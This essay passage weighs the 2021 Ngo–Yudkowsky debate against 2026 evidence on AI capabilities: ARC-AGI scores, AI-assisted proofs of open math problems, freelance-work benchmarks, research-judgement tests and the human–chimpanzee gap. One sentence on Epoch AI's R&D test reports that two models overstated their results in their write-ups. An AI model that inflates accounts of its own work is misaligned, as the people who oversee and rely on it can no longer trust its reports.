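| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Winning competition entry | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models | under 1% |
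| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% standard |

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) gives the o3 figure. The November figures come from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both November 2026). Yi-Chia Chen wrote the winning entry of December 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Competition entries run offline on puzzles that the entrants can't see, so their scores aren't exactly comparable with those of the commercial models.

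### Memory in ARC-AGI-3

The two scores for Astra come from running the same model with different software. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's earlier reasoning, condensing it when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the highest reasoning setting, switching to the adapted setup raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% and reduced the cost.

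Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software for the higher score. That seems too harsh on the model, because the adapted setup gives it no information about the games and only lets it keep what it has worked out, as a human player does. The standard score is still better for comparing companies' models, since the adapted setup differs between them.

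The difference also bears on whether Ngo's imagined AI scientist, which loses track of its work over a month, lacks only memory or relies on shallow patterns. For these games, much of the failure was due to memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

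GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation, kept track of the positions of objects and used the rules to plan. Astra therefore built a world-model, in a plain sense, of each unfamiliar game while playing it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But he said that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and he expected many problems in open-ended work.

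### Reasoning or practice for the test

Keeping the puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising their answers, but not from practising on thousands of similar ones. A company can have a model generate ARC puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle, called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC.

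A model can learn to solve many ARC puzzles by practising on ARC puzzles alone. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Mithil Vakde, describes a small transformer that can do nothing else. It trained on the puzzles for an hour and a half, with no text, and solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. But it solved only 7% of ARC-AGI-2, so this sort of practice is a poor explanation for a score of 95.8% on that test.

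ARC-AGI-3 is harder to practise for because the games differ more from each other. The designers judged two games too similar if a program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using a language model with public parameters. The system learned each game's rules by testing guesses and writing notes, without training on the test games. So the ability is not unique to OpenAI's model, although one of Frieder's submissions for each test used parameters adjusted by reinforcement learning.

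A better way to separate reasoning from practice is to give finished models a new kind of test before their makers can train for it. The ARC series has done this twice. OpenAI's o3 had done unusually well on the first test but scored 3% on the second. The leading models of March 2026 had made great progress on the second test but scored under 1% on the third. These results suggest that much of what the models had learned was specific to one kind of puzzle. However, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the puzzles as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers look for tasks that current models fail, initial scores will naturally be low and will exaggerate how narrow the models are. A fairer version would choose the new tasks without checking them against any model.

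Researchers could also apply Wu and colleagues' method to ARC by changing the colour code, the shape of the grid or the controls. A model that works out rules should score almost as well after these changes, while one that depends on practice with the usual format should do much worse. Researchers could also compare scores on famous and obscure tests, since companies have little reason to train for tests that nobody reports.

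ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes in a new game but not the practice it had beforehand. If Astra trained on a million similar games, it learned this skill far less efficiently than the human testers did, even though it then beat them. Judging how intelligent Astra is by Chollet's definition therefore requires knowing what it was trained on.

Practice could still have taught Astra something general. The hidden games have rules it had never met, so it at least learned how to investigate unfamiliar games on a grid, which is much broader than remembering solutions. Yudkowsky's picture of shallow patterns implies that each new kind of task needs its own large amount of training. AI systems took about five years to do well on the first ARC test, about a year on the second and about six months on the third. We would expect this if systems needed less new learning each time, but companies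 also had far more computation and a stronger incentive to try.

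## The record in mathematics, research and paid work

In 2026, AI systems solved many mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. These problems had no known answers to train on, whereas a company can prepare a model for a test by training it on thousands of similar puzzles. How far this favours Ngo over Yudkowsky depends on what each said about mathematics in 2021, when they agreed about it more than one might expect.

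### The 2021 exchange on mathematics

In the first conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo imagined training an AI to prove theorems, perhaps with one system setting problems for another. He thought it could become far better at this than people without having goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was overlooking the "Deep Stuff" that proving theorems requires. Yudkowsky thought a system with the general abilities people use to prove theorems would also tend to be good at other things, such as manipulating humans.

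Sixteen minutes later, Yudkowsky conceded that a shallow mind might prove the ABC conjecture by memory and search. Ngo replied that he had been thinking of a mind that understood mathematics more deeply than people do.

In his document of 25 September, Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research while still falling well short of general intelligence. He supposed that Yudkowsky disagreed. Yudkowsky wrote in a margin comment that he was "pretty fine" with a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis but "not so fine" with something designing molecular machinery to be made in factories built from proteins, which he considered a different order of problem.

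In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". Yudkowsky largely agreed, though he thought mathematics was perhaps not as shallow as Go, and noted that machines had mastered Go but not mathematics. Ngo expected mathematics to need new techniques, but a smaller change than Go had needed after chess. He then said they weren't finding strong disagreements.

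### Open problems solved in 2026

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model showed that it grows faster than that. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the main technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture.

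By July, people working with the AI model Fable had a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture implies that if a map moves every point of a space according to polynomial formulas and changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another set of polynomials can reverse it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. The model must therefore have had some good way of narrowing the search.

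On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of these problems were fully solved and that special cases were solved in another 27%. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of them. Each result took an average of about three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscriber's computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that almost every result came from a single agent working from a single prompt.

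One of the problems was whether an algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. They had hoped to extend that result to fractions by using a certain kind of formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's proof does not use such a definition.

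The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a particular function lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this sets the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Six weeks earlier, one of OpenAI's results had excluded zeros from a quarter of the strip where they could lie. Before that, mathematicians had excluded them only from a narrowing sliver.

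Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude. Alpöge had planned to work on the problem since student days, and chose the approach of combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. Claude supplied much of the technical argument, including parts that rely on a branch of number theory in which Alpöge had little expertise. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

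Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof passed four separate machine checks. A version posted five days later, only 76,000 lines long, also passed.

In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

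Trying a great many candidates cannot explain most of AI's record in mathematics. A system can look for a counterexample this way because it is a single object, but proving a general statement means covering infinitely many cases at once. djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was also about a fifth, with 78 counterexamples for 372 problems.

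### Recall, recombination and depth

These results rule out the idea that language models can only recall what they have read, since no text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The models could still have worked by fitting together memorised proof patterns, which is how Yudkowsky's shallow mind was supposed to prove something new.

The mathematician Roman Sauer describes recombination of this kind in his reaction to the October release, published in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He notes that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. One of his own is to replace a geometrical space with a certain object from another branch of mathematics. The model used this trick in its solutions to two problems that, in Sauer's view, "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative".

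The model may well have learned the trick from Sauer's papers, but using it on two such different problems counts as depth in Yudkowsky's sense. The unit distance result is further evidence of depth, because people were quickly able to reuse its technique on another major problem. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers could do all sorts of new things with them.

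The amount of search also seems smaller than Yudkowsky had in mind. He later described a shallow scientist as thinking "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute" instead of one deep thought an hour. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical October result took 1 million to 20 million tokens, which is a lot for a person to read but a tiny search for a chess program. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof look more like brute force, but the shorter version suggests that most of them were unnecessary.

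Other evidence points to less depth. Leech and colleagues quote one verdict of "nothing much" on the originality of the result that excluded zeros from part of the strip, and the model's output described its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, argues that the real product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems. Bessis counts a theorem as a second-best result if it takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminary definitions are right. A system that solves problems other people have posed may contribute little to that part of the subject. Yudkowsky's list of deep thinking included working out which questions to ask and inventing new ways to represent them.

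It is also hard to say how much of the depth came from people. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. Epoch AI refused to count one solution after an author said the human and AI reasoning probably couldn't be sharply separated in practice. The Riemann proof might fail this test too, because Alpöge chose the approach. Most of the October results are less ambiguous because each came from a single prompt, but OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten.

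The proofs seem to contain many steps of what Yudkowsky called medium depth, and perhaps a few deep ones. If the proofs are deep, Ngo was wrong to predict that machines could do mathematics shallowly, but his broader view gains support, because networks that started out predicting text have developed powerful abstractions. If the proofs are shallow, Ngo's prediction was right, but that is hardly evidence against Yudkowsky, who had agreed with it.

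Yudkowsky's remark about "Deep Stuff" suggests another test. If these systems use general abilities like ours to prove theorems, they should also be good at work unrelated to mathematics.

### Paid freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index to measure how much paid work AI agents can do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* says the benchmark contains 240 projects from 23 fields of freelance work, which took people over 6,000 hours in total. That averages about 25 hours per project. The projects include architectural drawings, video editing, audio, data analysis and web applications. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good.

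In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Scale AI valued the six projects it completed at $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, so they were worth about half as much per project as the average. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* put the best score at 16% by mid-2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

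A client usually rejects a project if any important part of it is bad, so the rise in the score may exaggerate the improvement in the agents. The last column of this table supposes that every project has ten parts, that all ten have to be acceptable, and that an agent is equally likely to succeed at each:

| Date | Best score | Projects completed, out of 240 | Success rate on each part |
|---|---|---|---|
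| October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | 69% |
| Mid-2026 | 16% | about 38 | 83% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | about 99 | 92% |

On these assumptions, a sixteenfold rise in completed projects requires only a moderate improvement in each part. The continuity view implies this kind of progress, with many half-competent systems along the way. The rise also occurred across 23 fields, most of which have little to do with each other or with competition mathematics.

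However, the index does not test every part of a job. The client has already chosen the project and written instructions, so the agent doesn't have to work out what is worth doing. Such freelance work is also common, so a model has probably seen many web pages, drawings and reports like the ones it has to produce. Yudkowsky could cite the 41.3% as evidence of how much paid work needs only shallow patterns.

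### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that ordinary benchmarks can mislead because they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because companies sometimes train for them. Epoch AI's tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, and people mark the results by the standards they apply to human work.

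In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch AI employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%. A model can earn most of the marks and still fail, because the marks it misses may be for something an employer would insist on.

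The faults Epoch AI found are rather close to what Yudkowsky meant by a lack of depth. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to check and revise their own work may not help much. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did.

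The two best models are 17 points apart, yet they roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The usual benchmarks mostly don't measure whatever makes Fable 5.2 better at this work. Anthropic's previous model had scored 65% only a month earlier, so the missing skills do not seem out of reach of current methods.

### Inventing a method and choosing experiments

Epoch AI set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Models had to invent a neural network training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not encountered. They could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already encountered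 the human method, so their results reveal little about their ability to invent one.

This is probably the best recent evidence for Yudkowsky's side. The models could draw on extensive knowledge of machine learning and measure whether an idea worked, yet they achieved almost nothing. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because Epoch AI chose a successful human method from all the ideas that a large field had tried. Most individual researchers would also fail to match it if given the same assignment.

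*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared models with people more directly, on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 chose which experiments to run and drew conclusions from the results. A separate coding agent, the same throughout, carried out the experiments, which separated research judgement from programming skill. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each problem for comparison. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computation as those attempts, meaning it could get equally far with about 43% as much.

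The efficiency of the best models on these problems had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Extending that trend back from October suggests that the December models were roughly a quarter as efficient as the best expert attempts. So the best models passed the experts through steady growth, at least on these eight problems.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In *TasteVal*, the model was given a question to investigate without wasting experiments, while Epoch AI's test depended on having one unusually good idea. Opus 5.5 may also be a better researcher than the two models Epoch AI tested. Still, picking informative experiments is part of what Yudkowsky thought would need deep cognition, and a model now does it better than experts in at least one science.

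### The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they claim that success in mathematics is a poor guide to success elsewhere.

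Yudkowsky argued for such a gap in a 2021 exchange with Ngo. Ngo suggested that if a field had too few simulations to learn from, people could train another narrow system to help supply them. Yudkowsky replied that this would not work where real tests are expensive, because the second system would also have too few examples to learn from. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because nobody can give a model thousands of attempts at running a company.

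AI systems' abilities are strikingly uneven by human standards. An AI system helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which no person had proved in 167 years, before any of the models Epoch AI tested could reliably plan a research project to Epoch AI's standard. Any Epoch AI employee can do that planning. The tested models are not exactly the ones that solved the famous problems, but they come from the same companies and the same year.

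It is less clear that the gap is growing. Both kinds of performance have risen fast, and they have no common scale. The Remote Labor Index can't be graded automatically, because a program can't tell whether a client would accept a video, yet its best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Fable 5.2's score on Epoch AI's work and the trend in *TasteVal* also show rapid improvement on open-ended tasks. Only GPT-6.2 Astra's 65% fits a growing gap, since it was no better than its predecessor's score a month before, although the model did better on several benchmarks.

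Ease of checking doesn't predict success very well, either. Epoch AI could measure exactly how good each new training method was, and the models still did badly. Software is easy to check by running it, but Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics on Epoch AI's scale and scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Success also seems to depend on what each company trains for. Current models may struggle most with tasks that need an original idea and give slow or costly feedback, as many important scientific questions do.

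### Agents that reason about the world

Ngo predicted agents that would reason about the world in increasingly impressive ways, but a system can solve mathematical problems without being such an agent. Proving a theorem doesn't require discovering hidden facts or working out what a client meant. The Riemann proof is therefore weaker evidence for Ngo's prediction than a competent freelance project, even though it is a far greater achievement.

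The open-ended results support the prediction fairly well. The agents of 2026 complete varied projects from written instructions about two times in five, and they choose experiments well when given a question. They are much less reliable at judging which findings matter or departing from existing ideas. This mixture of abilities suggests that no sharp transition has yet made these systems reliable in many new domains at once, though one may still come.

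Nearly all of this evidence comes from work that people do at a computer. Even the two open physics problems that Mowshowitz says Fable 5.2 solved were theoretical. Experiments in AI research are programs, which a model can run many times. Yudkowsky's doubts about molecular machinery concerned sciences with slow physical experiments, which these tests do not cover.

The same tests, however, cast doubt on his suspicion that systems without much general intelligence would stop improving at science before they reached the level of a tenth-percentile person. Opus 5.5 used its experiments better than the best of 24 experts did. Either shallow learning can go much further in research than he thought, or enough of it adds up to something deep. The second explanation is close to Ngo's proposal, and the steady improvement in *TasteVal* fits that explanation better than it fits a sudden change.

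## What the difference between humans and chimpanzees shows

The best-known argument for expecting a sudden jump in AI compares humans with chimpanzees. Humans prove theorems and build rockets and chimpanzees don't, yet their lineages separated only six or seven million years ago. If so little evolution could produce that difference, intelligence may have a threshold, and a system just below it might show few signs of the abilities it would gain by crossing it. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's later conversation, Ngo said he had found this argument fairly compelling until he thought about the details.

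### Ngo's explanation of the gap

Ngo doubted that humans had acquired a new cognitive algorithm since their split from chimpanzees, because the two species' brains are so similar and evolution had so little time. He thought that larger brains, small adaptations for learning from others, and a rich culture could explain the difference. The adaptations mostly affect motivation and attention. Human infants, for example, take a great interest in language and mimicry.

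In Ngo's view, chimpanzees have fairly general intelligence, but evolution never directed it towards technology. Skill with technology is far more useful in a culture that accumulates knowledge, which chimpanzees lacked. He predicted that chimpanzees with the human motivation to learn and cooperate, raised in equally rich surroundings, could do a range of manual jobs and perhaps operate machinery. The closest real cases are chimpanzees that people raised at home, such as Washoe, who learned some sign language. Ngo found these results moderately impressive but very uncertain, since few people had tried raising chimpanzees this way and those who did were probably inclined to report success.

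Ngo also imagined a species with a chimpanzee's general intelligence that was as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival. He claimed it would be superhuman at science. Yudkowsky found this hard to picture, and thought Ngo must be assuming that gradient descent can make a system good at anything without much general intelligence.

Ngo's other evidence from animals was that species range gradually from simple pattern-memorisers to those with sophisticated world-models. But he explicitly left humans out of this range, so we can't infer from it whether the step to humans was gradual too.

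### Brain size

Neuron counts support Ngo's claim that human brains are larger versions of a common design. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times the estimate for a chimpanzee. The human count is about what one would expect for a primate brain of that size. Brain growth also looks fairly gradual in the fossil record. In 2024, Thomas Püschel and colleagues reported that most of the growth in our ancestors' brains happened slowly within species, rather than in jumps from one species to the next.

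Brain size can't be the whole explanation, though. Long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, while humans have about 16 billion. The threefold difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees is also far smaller than the difference in size between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The similarity between human and chimpanzee brains doesn't rule out a new algorithm either. Ngo's argument makes a large redesign unlikely, but a few mutations might change how neurons learn without visibly altering the brain, just as a programmer can change what a program does by editing a few lines.

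### Learning from others

Experiments with children and apes give Ngo's second factor good support. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half and 106 chimpanzees. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes. On problems that involved learning from others or understanding them, the children got about 74% right and the chimpanzees about half as many. However, a two-year-old's mind is still developing, so the result doesn't show that adults and chimpanzees reason about the physical world equally well.

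Children also copy more faithfully than chimpanzees. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box, including some useless steps. When the box was transparent, so that the useless steps were obvious, the chimpanzees skipped them and the children copied them. Faithful copying preserves techniques that nobody understands, even though the chimpanzees' approach looks more intelligent.

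The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people have long depended on such techniques. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel summarises Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic. The hunter has to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat safely, and no individual could work out all the steps by reasoning. Instead, each generation copies its elders and makes small changes.

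Chimpanzees can learn skills from each other that they failed to invent themselves. In 2024, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported on a puzzle in which chimpanzees had to hold open a drawer, put a ball in it and close it again to get a peanut. None of the 66 chimpanzees solved it in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the skill. The difference between humans and chimpanzees in learning from others is therefore at least partly one of degree.

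### How a small difference can have large effects

Ngo thought that culture had been so limited before humans because its growth depends heavily on how faithfully each generation passes it on. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a population starts with 1,000 skills, passes on a fixed share of them each generation, and adds 5% to the skills it retains. After 400 generations, or about 10,000 years, it would have:

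| Share of skills passed on | Change per generation | Skills after 400 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | −1.3% | 5 |
| 95% | −0.25% | 370 |
| 96% | +0.8% | 24,000 |
| 97% | +1.85% | 1.5 million |

There is a threshold at about 95.2%, but individuals on either side of it are almost equally good at learning. So a huge gap in what two species achieve doesn't imply a similarly large gap in how they think.

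The archaeological evidence fits this idea reasonably well. In 2024, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault compared how many steps it took to make stone tools from different points in the last 3.3 million years. The tools stayed fairly simple until about 600,000 years ago, then became much more complex. They took this as a sign that culture had begun to accumulate. Improved reasoning could also have contributed, and it is hard to distinguish the two causes using stone tools.

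Most humans who ever lived did no science either, despite having brains much like ours. Yudkowsky told Ngo that humanity is "exactly the species that finds it barely possible to do science", because if less intelligence had been enough, some earlier species would have done it first. This weakens the chimpanzee argument, because if humans are only just intelligent enough to do science, their ancestors may have been only slightly less intelligent. Yudkowsky also cited signs of rapid selection over the last few millennia, and acknowledged that this was a more gradualist view.

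### Whether AI could cross a similar threshold

Ngo expected no comparable jump for AI because its makers train it on human culture from the beginning. Quintin Pope makes a related argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Each generation of animals performs billions of steps of learning, then dies and loses nearly all of what it learned. Culture let humans keep much more. Gradient descent already stores what a network learns in its parameters, so AI has no equivalent loss to overcome.

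This removes one possible cause of a jump but leaves others. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Ngo's document, suggested that AI systems might make very large gains once they made few enough mistakes per step to carry out long chains of reasoning. As the arithmetic of long tasks showed, a moderate fall in errors per step can turn near-certain failure into frequent success. Shulman also suggested that AI systems might develop a "super-culture" impossible for humans.

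Yudkowsky's example was that human brains "don't scale and mesh", whereas people could run more and more of an AI. Ngo replied that it was hard to make neural networks use more computation after training. Yudkowsky expected researchers to replace designs with that weakness before they reached general intelligence. He was roughly right, since o1 was trained in a new way that let it make good use of extra computation at run time. But its gains were steady, so this is better evidence for his general point than for a sudden transition.

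Ngo also argued that people will smooth out the effects of AI by doing whatever it can't yet do. He thought our ancestors would have developed more gradually if they could have learned from a more advanced species. Yudkowsky partly agreed, and expected businesses to combine human workers with AI systems that each did one thing well. But this smoothing applies to AI's effects on the world, so it is weak evidence about whether a network's learned algorithm changes abruptly.

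### Thresholds in history and an account kept secret

Yudkowsky argued from the human case that people should "guess some weird thresholds will also pop up" in the history of AI. He said they shouldn't treat the rise of culture as a unique event in a complicated history and expect the history of AI to be simple.

That is sensible advice, but we can't infer from it how many thresholds there will be, or how large. A history with dozens of small thresholds in different skills would look nearly smooth overall. We need a more specific explanation of why crossing one threshold would bring reliable reasoning across many new fields.

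Yudkowsky said he had a more detailed account, but he thought publishing a correct one would do harm, and he didn't want to win the debate with one he believed to be wrong. He suggested that Ngo might still be able to tell which way any detailed knowledge would push him. Ngo answered that learning more about the chimpanzee case had pushed him away from Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky conceded that he didn't know how to make the abstract argument for the point Ngo cared about.

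An outsider should give the secret account very little weight. People with a correct account and people with a sincere but mistaken one would both claim to have it and withhold it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An outsider therefore has to rely mainly on Yudkowsky's general reliability. He could have strengthened his case without revealing any methods by publishing dated forecasts of what GPT-like systems would fail to do. His silence isn't evidence that he had no such account, though, because his stated reason for it fits his long-held views about the dangers of AI.

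### Children's words and models' tokens

Even if humans and chimpanzees share an algorithm, that algorithm may be better than the ones AI companies use. Someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day will have taken in about 210 million words by the age of 18. One of the models described earlier was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 70,000 times as many. This comparison leaves out what a child sees and touches, but people who are blind from birth learn to reason well without sight.

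Steven Byrnes, a physicist who researches AI safety, thinks that language models have the wrong kind of learning algorithm. The cortex, the outer layer of the brain, consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and Byrnes argues that they run a single general learning method. The instructions for it must be simple enough to fit in the genome. Humans with the same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which existed when it evolved. Nobody yet knows how the method works, so Byrnes thinks somebody may discover it suddenly and need very little computation to use it, perhaps no more than one gaming graphics card provides.

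Byrnes illustrates the difference by imagining millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years, with no new data from outside. He doubts they would build up new knowledge as humanity did. They can work with new ideas in their context, the text they can read at one time, but he thinks lasting progress requires repeatedly building new ideas into their parameters.

Ngo's reply to the chimpanzee argument doesn't apply to Byrnes's argument, because Byrnes also believes that little changed in the brain after the split from chimpanzees. If the important algorithm is older than the split, AI could still be missing it, and researchers who found it might cause a sharp transition by changing the training algorithm.

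Richard Sutton similarly complained to Patel in 2025 that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He argued that they have no goals in the world, so they get no feedback from ordinary life on whether they acted well. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he adds that a model's parameters stop changing once people start using it. His former student Javed explains that simply updating a model after every new example would damage what it has already learned. Sutton thinks better algorithms can solve this problem, and the two have founded a company to develop them.

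Sutton thinks humans differ from other animals only in degree. He said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He also denied that children begin by imitating, but the evidence on this is mixed. In 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues found no sign of imitation in 106 babies during their first weeks, but the experiments with boxes show that older children imitate strongly. When Patel described Henrich's theory, Sutton accepted it but called imitation a small addition to learning by trial and error. That description seems wrong if imitation accounts for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

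### Evolution as earlier training

One answer to Byrnes and Sutton is that children don't start from nothing. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a reply to Sutton (reposted by MarketNews) that "Pretraining is our crappy evolution". On this view, pretraining, like evolution, provides a starting point that reinforcement learning can build on. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask agrees that babies and animals don't learn by imitation, but argues that learning everything from scratch would waste an enormous amount of computation, because evolution and culture have already done much of that learning.

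The human genome is too small for evolution to have given children anything like an encyclopedia. It has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most 6 billion bits, roughly a hundredth of GPT-3's estimated storage capacity. In a conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo noted that this "genomic bottleneck" forces each person to relearn what their parents knew, and Yudkowsky agreed. Evolution could still have given children a good learning method and useful expectations about objects and people, which is close to what Byrnes believes.

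In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, Patel raised the puzzle with Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei conceded that models need far more data than people, but guessed that this probably doesn't matter. He placed pretraining between evolution and a person's own learning, and said that trained models learn very well from what is in their context, which can hold up to a million tokens. Patel asked why, in that case, companies were still building special training environments to teach models to use ordinary software. Amodei answered that the aim was broad generalisation, as it had been with the varied text used to train GPT-2.

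GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support Amodei's point about context. The model learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people typically need, while its parameters stayed fixed. So at least one trained model can learn a new task about as efficiently as people, though only after a great deal of training and only if the task fits in its context. Whether notes and long contexts can replace years of learning on the job is still uncertain.

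The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much a network can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants can use at most 100 million words. The organisers reported that the best entries of the first year did better on the challenge's language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Much of the text that companies use is therefore unnecessary for learning grammar. But entrants typically trained on the same text many times, and in 2024 even the best entries did only slightly better than chance on a test of basic knowledge about the world. Networks trained on this little text have so far learned much more about language than about the world.

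### How much one natural case can count

Only one lineage on Earth has developed science, and all the species between us and our common ancestor with chimpanzees are extinct. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, we might see a more continuous range of intelligence between chimpanzees and humans. Without them, we would probably see a wide gap between living species even if intelligence had increased gradually.

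Suppose, for illustration, that such a gap would have a probability of 0.9 if the sharp-transition view were true and 0.6 if the continuity view were true. The gap would then favour the sharp-transition view by 1.5 to 1, which is weak evidence. It is even weaker evidence about AI, because a network differs from an evolving species in how it learns and what it keeps.

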